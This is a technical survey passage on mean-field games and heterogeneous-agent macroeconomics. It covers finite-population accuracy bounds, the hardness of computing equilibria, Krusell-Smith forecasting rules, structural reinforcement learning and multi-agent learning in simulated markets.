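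For a stationary equilibrium with discount factor $\gamma$, Yardim and colleagues require $L \le 1$ under every policy, and their bound is then of order $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\sqrt N$. The bound can be very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a million agents, the expression equals 1,000, but discounted rewards between 0 and 1 add up to at most 100.

The condition $L \le 1$ always holds if other agents affect an agent's rewards but not its transitions, as with farms that have separate storehouses and sell in a common market. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) obtains the $1/\sqrt N$ rate both for exploitability and for the objective of a designer who sets the market's rules.

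$L$ describes how the market changes over time when firms keep their policy fixed, whereas the factor of 35 that made the labour market hard to solve includes firms' re-optimising. If firms in that market keep posting the same number of vacancies, an accidental excess of employment shrinks to about 73% of its size each quarter, because fewer people are looking for work and vacancies take longer to fill. A market can therefore be very hard to solve and still behave much like its infinite version. The last-price growers' market has a factor of 1.2, so accidental deviations can grow and move it away from its infinite version.

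### A population that tips to one side

Yardim and colleagues also constructed a game in which the exponential growth occurs. Each agent is on the left or the right, and each round has two periods. In the first period, every agent picks A or B. In the second, the reward for A is proportional to the share of agents on the agent's own side, and the reward for B is proportional to the share on the other side. Rewards are scaled so that the larger share gives a reward of 1. A small bonus for the less popular choice makes an even mix of A and B the only equilibrium.

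All agents then draw a new side, whatever they chose. If a share $x$ was on the left, each goes left with probability

$$\tfrac12 + 8\,\big(x-\tfrac12\big),$$

cut off at 0 and 1. An infinite population that starts evenly split stays evenly split forever. In a finite population, the first draw leaves a small surplus on one side, and the rule multiplies that surplus by about eight every round. The table shows our calculation of the share on the larger side, starting from a typical first draw and ignoring later luck:

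| Agents | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 50.5% | 54% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.05% | 50.4% | 53% | 76% | 100% |

Multiplying the number of agents by 100 delays the herd by about one round. Once all agents are on the same side, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0. An agent with the mean-field policy still chooses between A and B with equal probability, so from then on it earns, on average, half as much as it would by always choosing A. With a million agents and 20 periods, always choosing A would raise its total reward from about 6.6 to 9.8.

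Yardim and colleagues use this game to derive a lower bound: either $N$ is at least of order $2^H$, or exploitability is at least of order $H$. For $H = 20$, $2^H$ is about a million. But the bound describes only growth rates. With a million agents, the constants in the proof guarantee a gain only for horizons longer than about 115 periods. We calculate that the game itself would need about $10^{18}$ agents, far more than the bound suggests, to keep the typical split within six points of even for 20 periods.

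The infinite model gives the wrong answer even though the finite game is not hard to play. Yardim and colleagues observe that the finite game has a simple fixed policy whose exploitability per period becomes small over a long horizon.

In a discounted version of the game, exploitability is at least of order $N^{-\log_2(1/\gamma)}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the exponent is about $-0.0145$, so a million agents reduce the bound to about 0.82 of its one-agent size, and halving it takes about $6\times10^{20}$ agents. A $1/\sqrt N$ rate would give a reduction to 0.001 of the one-agent size with a million agents. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a million agents reduce the bound to 0.12 of its one-agent size.

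These are worst cases, and a factor of eight per round is extreme, but the same condition appears in other settings. *Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (2026), which lets only some agents act at a time, proves a $1/\sqrt N$ bound that also fails when transitions depend too strongly on the population.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Even if the infinite model is accurate, it may be hard to solve. Yardim and colleagues proved that computing a mean-field equilibrium is in general *PPAD-complete*. As *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) explains, PPAD covers problems that always have a solution but have no known efficient algorithm. In the problem that defines the class, we are given one end of a path through an enormous network and must find another end. Following the path always works, but the path can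 be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a fast algorithm for computing mean-field equilibria would give fast algorithms for the whole class, including for Nash equilibria of ordinary games with a few players. Replacing those players with an infinite population therefore does not make the worst cases easier.

The hard cases can look simple. Two periods are enough, even if no agent affects another's transitions and rewards are linear in the population. The proof for linear rewards starts from any two-player game and assigns half the population to each player's role. Agents choose a strategy in the first period. In the second, they earn what that strategy would earn against the mix of strategies in the other half. An equilibrium of the population is then an equilibrium of the two-player game. (This linear result concerns arbitrarily precise solutions and leaves room for algorithms that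 are fast at moderate precision.)

One step in computing a stationary equilibrium is finding a distribution that reproduces itself under a fixed policy. This step alone is PPAD-complete, even though it involves no optimisation.

By contrast, a known MDP can be solved in polynomial time, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) lists it among the P-complete problems. A modeller can therefore check a proposed equilibrium quickly even if finding one is slow. The contraction and monotonicity conditions from the mean-field methods matter because they exclude the hard cases. As with the results on independent learners, the hardness depends on an unproved belief about PPAD. Proving that belief would also settle whether P equals NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls the biggest open problem in mathematics.

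### Oblivious equilibrium

Economists came to the question of accuracy through models of industries in which firms invest, enter and leave. In a *Markov perfect equilibrium*, each firm's decisions depend on its own state, such as the quality of its product, and the states of all its rivals. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy point out in *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (2008) that storing one such decision rule for an industry of 20 firms with 40 possible states each would take more than 20 million gigabytes.

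They proposed *oblivious equilibrium* as an approximation. Each firm looks only at its own state and assumes that the rest of the industry is always at its long-run average. If $\lambda$ firms enter per period, the average number of firms at quality $x$ is $\lambda$ times the expected time a firm spends at that quality. The firms' policy must be optimal against these averages, and firms enter until a newcomer expects just to recover its entry cost. This is a mean-field equilibrium with entry and exit, but the firms need not be price-takers. They take the make-up of the industry as given when they decide whether to invest or leave, but they can still charge more than their costs in each period.

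Weintraub and colleagues measure the error as how much a firm could gain from a strategy that tracks every rival's actual state, averaged over industry states weighted by how often each occurs. In Yardim and colleagues' test, the deviating agent sees only its own state, so it has fewer ways to gain.

A growing number of firms is not enough to make this gain vanish. Weintraub and colleagues give the example of Microsoft, whose rivals would do badly if they ignored what it was doing, however many of them there were. Their theorem therefore includes a *light-tail condition*. Let $g(x)$ be the largest relative change in any firm's profit that a small change in the share of firms at quality $x$ can cause, and let $\tilde x$ be the quality of a randomly chosen firm. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there must be a quality level $z$ such that, in markets of every size,

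$$\mathbb E\big[g(\tilde x)\,\mathbf 1\{\tilde x>z\}\big]\le\varepsilon .$$

Firms with a large effect on others must be so rare that their expected effect is negligible. In a standard model of consumer choice, this holds if buyers respond weakly enough to quality and average quality stays bounded as the market grows. A log-normal distribution of quality with bounded parameters meets the condition on average quality despite its fairly heavy tail, but a Pareto distribution with parameter 1 does not, because it has no finite mean.

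Suppose, for example, that the second-largest firm is half the size of the largest, the third-largest is a third the size, and so on. The largest of 1,000 firms has 13% of the market, and the largest of a million still has 7%.

The condition applies to the equilibrium, so a modeller has to compute the equilibrium before checking whether the condition holds. *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* (2010) gives conditions on a model's ingredients that let a modeller rule out dominant firms before computing the equilibrium. One example is that each further improvement in quality adds less to profit than the one before. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes later extensions of oblivious equilibrium to industries with a few leaders and many small rivals.

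The number of firms needed varies widely. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2005), in a working-paper version, developed error bounds that a researcher can compute for a particular industry. They found that the approximation is often useful with hundreds of firms and sometimes with tens. It works in one of their examples even though the four largest firms have nearly the whole market, but in another it works poorly until there are more than a thousand firms.

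### What to check before assuming price-taking

To account for concentration, a modeller can replace the number of participants with an effective number, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the market share of participant $i$. If luck affects each participant in proportion to its size, it averages out only as well as it would across this many equal participants. The effective number is 34 for the 1,000 firms in the Pareto-like example and 126 for the million firms. A participant whose actions visibly move the price needs to be modelled as a separate player.

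A modeler can estimate feedback by freezing all policies and running the simulation twice with the same random draws, starting from two slightly different populations. Dividing the difference between the populations after one period by their initial difference gives an estimate of $L$ near those populations. The modeler should test larger differences separately, because feedback can be stronger elsewhere.

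The horizon determines how much this feedback matters. For a discounted problem, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is a reasonable substitute for the horizon, which gives 100 periods at $\gamma = 0.99$. The next table gives our estimates of how many equal agents are needed to keep the typical deviation from an even split to one percentage point. The estimates are for a simple market in which agents redraw one of two states every period, as in the left-right game, but with a feedback factor of $L$ instead of eight.

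| Feedback $L$ | After 20 periods | After 100 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.9 | 13,000 | 13,000 |
| 1.0 | 53,000 | 250,000 |
| 1.2 | 12 million | $6\times10^{19}$ |

When feedback is clearly below 1, a few thousand agents may be enough to make price-taking accurate, and the horizon hardly matters. When feedback is above 1, price-taking can still be reasonable over a few periods, but extending the horizon requires a very large number of additional agents.

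These estimates assume that each agent's random shocks are independent of everyone else's. A recession or a bad harvest affects all agents at once, so adding more agents does not average it out. Carmona and Laurière note that such common randomness can keep even an infinite population correlated.

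## Economies with common shocks: what agents need to forecast

The mean-field methods described so far solve for an aggregate that stays constant, or for a path of aggregates that agents know in advance. Neither exists when there are common shocks, such as recessions or bad harvests, because the aggregate then depends on shocks nobody has seen yet. A modeller could in principle compute a separate path for every sequence of shocks, but if productivity can be high or low each year, there are about a billion possible sequences over 30 years.

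The equilibrium must therefore be a rule that gives the price in every situation the market might be in. Finding this rule is easy when a few facts describe the situation, but becomes nearly impossible as the number of facts grows.

### A market where one number is enough

Suppose we add weather to the growers' market. Growers who expect a price $e$ still plant $1.2e$ crates, but the weather adds $u_t$ crates to the harvest (or removes some, if $u_t$ is negative). The price is then

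$$p_t = 10 - 1.2\,e_t - u_t, \qquad u_t = 0.5\,u_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t .$$

Half of last season's effect carries over, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the effect of new weather, with mean zero. The price never settles, but growers can still forecast it correctly on average. If they all use the rule $e_t = a + b\,u_{t-1}$, the average price after weather $u_{t-1}$ is $10 - 1.2a - (0.5+1.2b)\,u_{t-1}$. The forecast equals this average when $a \approx 4.55$ and $b \approx -0.23$. After a season in which the weather added 2 crates, growers forecast a price of 4.09, plant less than usual, and receive 4.09 on average.

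Economists say that agents have *rational expectations* when their forecasts agree with the model's predictions, given the information available. John Muth proposed the idea in 1961, using a market much like this one. These growers need only last season's weather to make such forecasts, because they are all alike.

### Same prices today, different prices next year

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith studied an economy in 1998 that has since become a standard test case. Households earn uncertain wages that they cannot insure, and save by owning capital, which firms rent. If each household supplies one unit of labour, average capital is $K$ and productivity is $z$, the interest rate and the wage are

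$$r = \alpha z K^{\alpha-1} - \delta, \qquad w = (1-\alpha)\,z K^{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is capital's share of output and $\delta$ is the rate at which capital wears out. Productivity is the common shock.

Today's prices depend only on $K$ and $z$. Next year's prices also depend on how much people save, and so on who owns the capital. Suppose that in a bad year every household wants to run down its wealth by 1, but nobody can borrow. With $\alpha = 0.36$, $\delta = 0.08$ and $z = 1$ in both years, we get:

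| | Equal economy | Unequal economy |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth today | everyone has 4 | half have 0, half have 8 |
| Average capital today | 4 | 4 |
| Interest rate and wage today | 6.8%, 1.05 | 6.8%, 1.05 |
| Wealth next year | everyone has 3 | half have 0, half have 7 |
| Average capital next year | 3 | 3.5 |
| Interest rate and wage next year | 9.8%, 0.95 | 8.1%, 1.00 |

Today's prices and average capital are not enough to tell these economies apart. To make the best possible forecast, a household has to know the distribution of wealth, even though other people's wealth affects it only through prices.

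### The Master equation

Let $s$ be a household's own wealth and income, and $g$ the distribution of wealth and income across all households. A household with rational expectations solves

$$V(s,g,z) = \max_{c}\Big\{u(c) + \beta\,\mathbb E\big[V(s',g',z')\mid s,g,z\big]\Big\},$$

where $c$ is consumption, $u(c)$ is the utility it gives, and $\beta$ is the discount factor (economists' usual symbol for $\gamma$). Mathematicians call this the *Master equation*, and some have nicknamed it the "Monster equation".

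It is an ordinary Bellman equation except that one of its state variables is a distribution. If a modeller divides households into 600 types, by 200 levels of wealth and three of income, and rounds each type's share of the population to the nearest tenth, there are about $2\times10^{21}$ possible distributions, even though rounding to tenths is far too coarse. The household also has to know everyone else's saving policy, because that policy determines $g'$.

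The difficulty comes entirely from forecasting. Once the policy and the shock are known, a single matrix multiplication moves the distribution forward by a year. Simulating such an economy therefore takes little computation, even when solving its households' problem takes a lot.

Many economists avoid the problem by studying small fluctuations around a steady state, using linear approximations in which people act as if they knew future prices for certain. Benjamin Moll, in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, objects that this rules out the study of financial crises. His example is a process with two stable levels. Random shocks occasionally move it from the high level to the low one, where it can remain for a long time, but an approximation around the high level always predicts a return to that level.

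### Krusell and Smith's forecasting rule

Krusell and Smith replaced the distribution with its average. Their households forecast next year's capital with a rule of the form

$$\ln K' = a_z + b_z \ln K,$$

with separate coefficients for each level of productivity. The household's state consists of its own wealth and income, average capital, and productivity. A loop finds the coefficients:

1. Guess $a_z$ and $b_z$.
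2. Solve the household's Bellman equation, using the rule to forecast capital and therefore prices.
3. Simulate a large population that follows the solution through many years of random productivity.
4. Regress each year's average capital on the previous year's, separately for each productivity level.
5. Stop if the estimates match the guess. Otherwise, move the guess toward them and return to step 2.

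This is the basic mean-field procedure with a forecasting rule in place of a fixed aggregate. The rule gives the same forecast for both economies in the table above, so it cannot always be right. But the distribution of wealth matters only because saving is not linear in wealth. In Krusell and Smith's economy, most of the capital belongs to households whose saving is nearly linear, so average capital alone gives very good forecasts.

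The loop is slow when prices are hard to compute. In an economy that Mark Huggett introduced in 1993, households lend to one another, and the interest rate has to make total lending equal total borrowing. With common shocks, the solver has to search for that rate in every simulated year, and the loop repeats the simulation many times. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* recounts that the organisers of a comparison of solution methods, published in 2010, first asked the participating teams to solve both economies. No team solved Huggett's, and the organisers dropped it.

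In 2021, Jiequn Han, Yucheng Yang and Weinan E instead kept the distribution in the household's state. Their method, DeepHAM, trains deep neural networks on simulated data to approximate the value and policy functions. It is meant to find the full rational-expectations solution, so the networks have to handle a very large input.

| Approach | What the household conditions on, besides its own wealth and income |
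|---|---|
| Master equation, DeepHAM | the whole distribution and productivity |
| Krusell and Smith | average capital and productivity |
| Structural reinforcement learning | current prices, and productivity where it matters directly |

### Structural reinforcement learning

Yang, Chiyuan Wang, Andreas Schaab and Moll published a method called structural reinforcement learning in December 2025. A household's policy is a table that gives its consumption for each combination of wealth, income, productivity and current prices. For Huggett's economy the table has 360,000 entries. The method uses neither the distribution nor a forecasting rule.

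A Bellman equation in these variables would need the probability of each price next year given only this year's price. Current prices do not determine those probabilities, as the two economies above illustrate. But one can still estimate a policy's value by simulating many complete histories and averaging the utility it yields.

"Structural" means that households know their own budget and the probabilities of changes in their own income. They have to learn only about prices and common shocks. In Huggett's economy, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

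1. **Simulate.** Draw 512 random histories of productivity, each 170 years long, and start each with a distribution of households $g$.
2. **Clear the market.** The policy table gives each type's saving at 20 possible interest rates. Weighting by $g$ gives total saving at each rate. Total saving must be zero, since every loan has a borrower. If it is −0.02 at a rate of 3.6% and 0.03 at 3.9%, a straight line between them puts the market rate at 3.72%.
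3. **Move forward.** Update $g$ using the households' policies at that rate, and go on to the next year.
4. **Evaluate.** Follow one household through each history $n$, using the probabilities $d_t^n(s)$ that it is in each state in year $t$. Its average discounted utility over the $N$ histories is

$$\mathcal L = \frac1N\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\beta^t\sum_s d^n_t(s)\,u\big(c(s,z^n_t,p^n_t)\big).$$

5. **Improve.** Differentiate $\mathcal L$ with respect to every entry in the table, treating the prices as constants, and move the entries a small step in the direction that raises $\mathcal L$.
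6. **Repeat** until no entry changes by more than 0.0003.

The algorithm tracks two distributions, and both depend on the same policy table. The population $g$ determines prices, while $d$ describes one household's prospects. The derivative in step 5 includes the effect of a policy change on $d$ but leaves out its effect on prices through $g$. Without this restriction, the derivative would include the price effect of all households changing policy together, and the algorithm would look for the saving plan that is best for them jointly, as in mean-field control. The electricity-market simulator described earlier uses the same restriction in its price-taking mode.

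For a given history of prices, the derivative is exact. The program does not need to sample individual households' income shocks, because $d$ already weights every possible outcome by its probability. Random variation enters only through the common shocks. An ordinary policy-gradient method would have to estimate all these effects from sampled rewards.

Prices here adjust fully to each new policy. In the two-timescale Q-learning algorithm, a fast-moving field was supposed to lead to the planner's solution, but the restricted derivative prevents that here. If the updates stop, no household could gain from a small change in its policy at the prices it faces, though nobody has proved that they must stop.

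The market also has to clear early in training, when policies are poor and households may not save more as the interest rate rises. Yang and colleagues therefore start from the policy that would be optimal if income and the interest rate never changed, and hold the starting distribution fixed for the first 50 updates.

### Solution times and accuracy

The third test economy is a heterogeneous-agent New Keynesian (*HANK*) model. Households also choose how much to work, and firms pay a cost to change their prices, so current inflation depends on the inflation firms expect later. Most methods add a separate loop for these expectations. Yang and colleagues give firms their own policy, which sets inflation based on the wage and productivity, and train it on the same simulated histories as the households' policy.

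| Model | Main difficulty | Average updates | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krusell–Smith | distribution affects future prices | 438 | 57 seconds |
| Huggett with common shocks | interest rate has to clear a loan market | 481 | 75 seconds |
| HANK | firms' inflation expectations | 497 | 200 seconds |

The times are averages of ten runs on one Nvidia A100 processor. Solving only the household's problem in Huggett's economy, with interest rates following a given random process, took 39 seconds. Finding the equilibrium as well therefore took only about twice as long.

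Value iteration can also solve that household problem, and the two methods gave almost identical consumption policies. This agreement shows that the optimiser works, but it does not test the restriction to current prices, because the given process was designed so that the current rate is all that is needed to forecast the next one.

Yang and colleagues compared their solution of the Krusell–Smith economy with DeepHAM's. Starting from the same distribution and with the same shocks, the two produced nearly indistinguishable paths of total consumption and capital. But this economy is a favourable case. By the formulas above, $w/(r+\delta) = (1-\alpha)K/\alpha$, so households that see only current prices can work out average capital, and then productivity. This is exactly the information that Krusell and Smith gave their households, and it was already known to be nearly enough.

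The restriction is more severe in Huggett's economy, where households have only a single interest rate to use in place of the distribution. Yang and colleagues solved this model again with last year's interest rate added to the household's state, but did not compare it with a rational-expectations solution. For a given income, productivity and current rate, consumption was almost the same whatever last year's rate had been. Knowing one extra price therefore helps these households little. The full history could still help more, and a price can improve forecasts without changing consumption much.

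Yang and colleagues also argue that the distribution has a large effect on the Krusell–Smith economy, because total consumption ranges from about 1.24 to 1.6 in years with nearly the same productivity. But average capital varies between those years, which would produce a similar kind of spread even if all households were identical, so the range does not isolate the effect of inequality.

The remaining errors are small for most households. The average gap between lending and borrowing in a Huggett simulation is about 0.000004, and in the HANK model bond demand differs from supply by 0.22% on average. Policies from ten training runs agree closely except for very rich households, which seldom appear in the simulations. When Yang and colleagues trained the Krusell–Smith model on only 24 histories, rich households' choices differed noticeably between runs.

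### What restricted perceptions give up

The solution is a *restricted perceptions equilibrium*, in which forecasts use limited information but fit the outcomes they help produce. Here, the policy must be the best of those that depend only on the household's own state, productivity and current prices. Markets must also clear, and the distribution must be the one the policy generates. A rational-expectations equilibrium does not restrict what the policy may depend on.

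To see the effect of that limit in the growers' market, suppose all growers ignore the weather and forecast the average price every season. The consistent forecast is again 4.55, and the price is $4.55 - u_t$, so they are right on average. But after a season in which the weather added 2 crates, the price averages 3.55, one unit below the forecast. Growers who took the weather into account would have planted less and received 4.09. Because no one adjusts planting, the variance of the price is also about 25% higher than under rational expectations.

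Rational expectations also leave the modeller no choice about beliefs, whereas a restricted equilibrium depends on which variables the modeller lets agents see. A market whose growers watch the weather has a different equilibrium from one whose growers ignore it, even if costs and customers are the same. A modeller who uses a restricted equilibrium therefore needs a reason for the choice of variables, or evidence that adding more makes little difference.

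When current prices do not contain all the relevant information, the best action at a given price depends on which hidden situations usually accompany that price. This can vary with the starting state, so no single policy may be best from all of them. The algorithm averages over starting states with equal weights, and other weights could give a somewhat different policy.

Yang and colleagues suggest financial crises as a promising application, although they have not yet modelled one. Agents that learn from simulated histories have the least data about rare events, so a crisis model would need many more histories or deliberate sampling of crises.

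### Remembering past prices

A policy could also use the entire history of prices. In *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026) add a recurrent neural network, which compresses past observations into a running summary. All households see the same prices, so the program computes one summary per period for the whole population. Separate summaries of private histories would be too numerous to track, so Wibault and colleagues assume that a household that knows its own current state and the public history can learn nothing more about the economy from its own past.

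In a Krusell–Smith-type economy, the policies with and without memory were about equally exploitable when measured against a deviating agent with perfect information. Both methods converged roughly ten times as fast as reinforcement-learning programs that treated the households' own transitions as unknown.

Each simulation lasted 128 periods, and agents could not see the date. Only agents with memory learned to spend their wealth as the end approached, which lowered wages and raised interest rates. Wibault and colleagues call this behaviour more realistic. Real economies have no final period, however, so the result mainly shows that memory lets agents infer a fact they could not learn from current prices.

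In another, more natural test of theirs, agents want to be near a beach bar while it is open but are penalized if they are next to it when it closes, which may happen halfway through the simulation. Agents with memory moved away just before the possible closing time, while those without memory did not anticipate it. Wibault and colleagues observed stable convergence in all their experiments but give no guarantee that the method reaches an equilibrium.

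### Learning a forecasting rule from experience

Economists studied agents who learn to forecast prices long before they used reinforcement learning. In *adaptive learning*, agents estimate a forecasting rule from past data and revise it as new data arrive. Albert Marcet and Thomas Sargent published central convergence results in 1989, and George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja wrote the standard book on the subject in 2001.

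Suppose the growers know that the weather matters but do not know the coefficients $a$ and $b$. Each season they regress past prices on the previous season's weather and use the estimates to forecast. If they currently use $a$ and $b$, the prices they produce fit a rule with coefficients $10-1.2a$ and $-0.5-1.2b$. New data pull the estimates toward these values. As the data accumulate, each revision becomes smaller, and the estimates come to follow the differential equations

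$$\frac{da}{d\tau} = (10-1.2a)-a, \qquad \frac{db}{d\tau} = (-0.5-1.2b)-b ,$$

where $\tau$ is a rescaled measure of time. Both lead to the rational-expectations values of 4.55 and −0.23. Evans and Honkapohja call this property *expectational stability*. It is the reason for the condition, mentioned with the cobweb market, that the price must respond to average expectations by less than 1.

If growers leave the weather out of the regression and average past prices, only the first equation applies. They converge to the restricted perceptions equilibrium and stay there, however much data they collect.

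Krusell and Smith's loop also estimates a forecasting rule by regression, but households keep the same rule throughout each long simulation. Adaptive learners change their rule during the simulation, so a run of good years can raise expectations and contribute to a boom. Margaret Jacobson used a model with adaptive learners in 2025 to study the American housing boom of the 2000s.

The convergence results describe what happens after unlimited time. Moll warns that learning may be slow in practice and may never converge in a complicated, changing economy. Structural reinforcement learning belongs to the same mathematical family of methods, but it makes up for the shortage of data by simulation. Real households live through a single history, whereas the method simulates about 87,000 years of Huggett's economy for each policy update.

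### Moll's case against rational expectations

Moll considers rational expectations unrealistic as well as hard to compute. In a rational-expectations model, someone considering a mortgage forecasts interest rates by forecasting who will own which assets across the whole economy. If specialists with powerful computers can barely solve that problem, he argues, economists should not assume that households solve it. Rational expectations became popular partly because they made models easier to compute and fit to data, but in models with many different households they now make both harder.

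He proposes three criteria for a replacement. It should make the household's problem easier to solve, agree with evidence on how people form expectations, and let beliefs respond when policy changes. The last criterion guards against the Lucas critique.

One objection comes from the arguments that first made rational expectations popular. Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott complained in 1971 that when people forecast with a fixed formula, their errors are persistent, costly and easy to correct. Moll accepts much of this. He wants beliefs to be approximately right in familiar conditions, but allows larger errors in situations people have not seen before, such as a pandemic. He also suggests judging errors by how much they reduce welfare.

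Krusell and Smith's method gives households a manageable problem, but Moll knows of no evidence that people forecast average wealth to predict interest rates, as its households do. He finds it more promising to let households forecast prices directly, as some later versions of the method do. He also rejects, for this purpose, behavioural models that first compute rational expectations and then distort them, because they still require solving the original computational problem.

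Milton Friedman offered a more general defence of rationality assumptions in 1953. He argued that people may act *as if* they had solved a problem they could not write down, as a skilled billiard player acts as if calculating angles. The close match with DeepHAM gives this argument some support in the Krusell–Smith economy, where households that see only prices produce nearly the same totals as fully rational ones. But the match also means a modeller can get those totals without solving the Master equation. Friedman's defence is weaker for financial crises, because few people have been through enough of them to learn from practice.

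Moll concedes that his criticism also applies, with less force, to models of identical households, and that the case for the alternatives remains speculative. Structural reinforcement learning does not meet all his criteria either. Yang and colleagues state that it is a way to compute equilibria, not a realistic account of human learning, and that it fails his criterion of agreement with evidence. Surveys find that people disagree widely about the economy's future and give extra weight to what they have lived through, whereas in the algorithm all households share one policy and learn from the same unbiased sample of histories. To turn it into a theory of human learning, Yang and colleagues would have agents update continuously as they live through events and give some experiences more weight than others.

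## Simulating every agent with multi-agent learning

Mean-field methods use one policy to represent a whole population. This keeps the computation small and gives it a definite target, but it suits some markets badly because their participants are not interchangeable. Examples include a government that sets taxes and a factory that sells its waste heat to the plant next door. A modeller can instead make every participant a learner, train them all together and observe how the market behaves. Each learner's environment is then non-stationary again, because the other learners are changing too.

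### When separate learners are worth the trouble

Differences between participants are, on their own, a weak reason to simulate every agent. A mean-field model can treat a household's skill as a state that never changes, provided there are not too many types. The case for separate learners is stronger when it matters who trades with whom. *Adaptive Agents in Spatial Double-Auction Markets* (Mastio, Saves and colleagues, 2026) simulates firms that sell by-products to nearby firms. Each seller learns what fraction of a fixed outside price to ask, adds the cost of transport, and pays a landfill charge for whatever it cannot sell. If transport costs 1 per kilometre, a seller 5 kilometres from a buyer can ask 25 more than a rival 30 kilometres away and still match the rival's delivered price. A model with a single representative seller would leave out this advantage because that seller has no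 location.

Trading rules are another reason. In several of the simulations below, nothing forces prices to balance supply and demand, so shops run out of goods and firms go bankrupt.

Some modellers also care more about how a market develops than about where it ends up. A simulation produces two paths. The first is the training, which can take hundreds of thousands of simulated periods and includes random experiments no real firm would make. The second is the path of the economy while trained agents follow their policies, including its booms and bankruptcies. The economic results usually describe this second path.

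If the participants are small and alike, and only the equilibrium matters, the mean-field loop is the better tool.

### The stochastic game

The formal setting is the Markov game from the discussion of drift, which economists call a *stochastic game*. With $N$ players, the transition probabilities are $P(s'\mid s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$ and player $i$'s reward is $r_i(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$. In most market simulations a player sees only part of the state, such as its own stock and the average price, and its policy $\pi_i$ depends on that observation. Player $i$ tries to maximise

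$$J_i(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s_t,a_t^1,\dots,a_t^N)\Big].$$

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise its $J_i$ by changing $\pi_i$ alone. With one player, the game is an ordinary decision problem with a fixed environment. The behaviour of a participant that follows a fixed rule is part of $P$, so that participant does not count as a player. If three firms in an economy of 100 learn and the other 97 follow fixed rules, the game has three players.

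Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for training learners in such a game instead of computing its equilibrium. The equilibrium is too hard to compute for games of realistic size, and it depends on the assumption that each household knows the complete state of the economy.

### Four training schemes

*Independent learning* gives each agent a separate network or table and does not directly address drift. Many simulations slow the drift with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), an algorithm that keeps updates small by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, in one update.

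With *shared parameters*, all agents of one type use a single network. The network takes each agent's own observations and characteristics as input, so agents can still behave differently. A population of 1,000 households has one changing policy instead of 1,000, and that policy learns from every household's experience, which makes its updates less erratic. Each household's environment still drifts, because every update changes all 1,000 households at once. Sharing a network does not by itself make the agents act as a cartel, because each agent's experience moves the network toward actions that raised that agent's own reward, regardless of their effect on the others.

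*Centralised training with decentralised execution* relies on the modeller being able to see everything. During training, each agent's critic receives the actions of all agents, so it estimates $Q_i(s,a^1,\dots,a^N)$ instead of $Q_i(s,a^i)$. The actor still receives only what that agent could see in the market, and the modeller discards the critic after training. For the coffee stall whose discount fails when the neighbour also discounts, an ordinary critic has to revise its value for a discount whenever the neighbour's habits change. A critic that receives both prices can store the two cases separately, and tomorrow's state in each case does not depend on anyone's habits. The value of later days still depends on them, so some drift remains. The critic's input also grows with the number of agents, which makes the method awkward for large populations.

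*Staged training* keeps the policies of some groups fixed while others learn. Simulated economies often need it because early experiments can shut the economy down. A government that tries tax rates at random will sometimes take all of its citizens' income. The citizens learn that working earns them nothing, and once nobody works, changing the tax rate has no effect.

Curry, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained consumers first, against fixed prices and wages. They then let prices and wages vary over a gradually widening range, so that consumers learned to respond to all of them. The firms started to learn only after that, and the government went through the same two steps last. When a new group began to learn, the groups trained before it already had a response to most of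 what it might do. The simulation also slowly raised the consumers' dislike of work. Curry and colleagues admit that the schedule may influence which outcome the economy reaches.

### What vanishing regret guarantees

None of these schemes comes with a proof that a market of learners reaches a Nash equilibrium. The best general guarantee concerns regret, the shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight. In a game that repeats a single situation, with $u_i$ as player $i$'s payoff in one round, regret after $T$ rounds is

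$$R_i(T)=\max_{a}\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a,a_t^{-i})-\sum_{t=1}^{T}u_i(a_t^i,a_t^{-i}).$$

If no player's average regret $R_i(T)/T$ stays above zero in the long run, the empirical distribution of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) describes algorithms that meet this regret condition even for a seller that observes only its own profit. Q-learning and PPO, which most economic simulations use, are not guaranteed to meet it.

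A coarse correlated equilibrium can be a strange outcome. Suppose two coffee stalls do better side by side because together they draw a crowd. Each morning, each owner chooses between the market square and the harbour. An owner in the square can also pay 0.5 to rent a sign that attracts nobody.

| Own choice | Profit if the neighbour is in the square | Profit if the neighbour is at the harbour |
|---|---|---|
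| square | 3 | 1 |
| square, with sign | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| harbour | 1 | 3 |

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player ever rents the sign. Both always go to the square, both always go to the harbour, or each tosses a coin to choose between the two.

Now suppose the owners alternate. On odd days both go to the harbour, and on even days both go to the square and rent signs. Each earns 2.75 a day on average. An owner who had done the same thing every day would have averaged 2 at the harbour, 2 at the square without a sign, and 1.5 at the square with one. Neither owner has any regret, so their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, although both waste money on signs every second day. The regret formula compares their earnings only with those from one fixed action, so it misses the improvement of leaving out the sign whenever they would have rented one.

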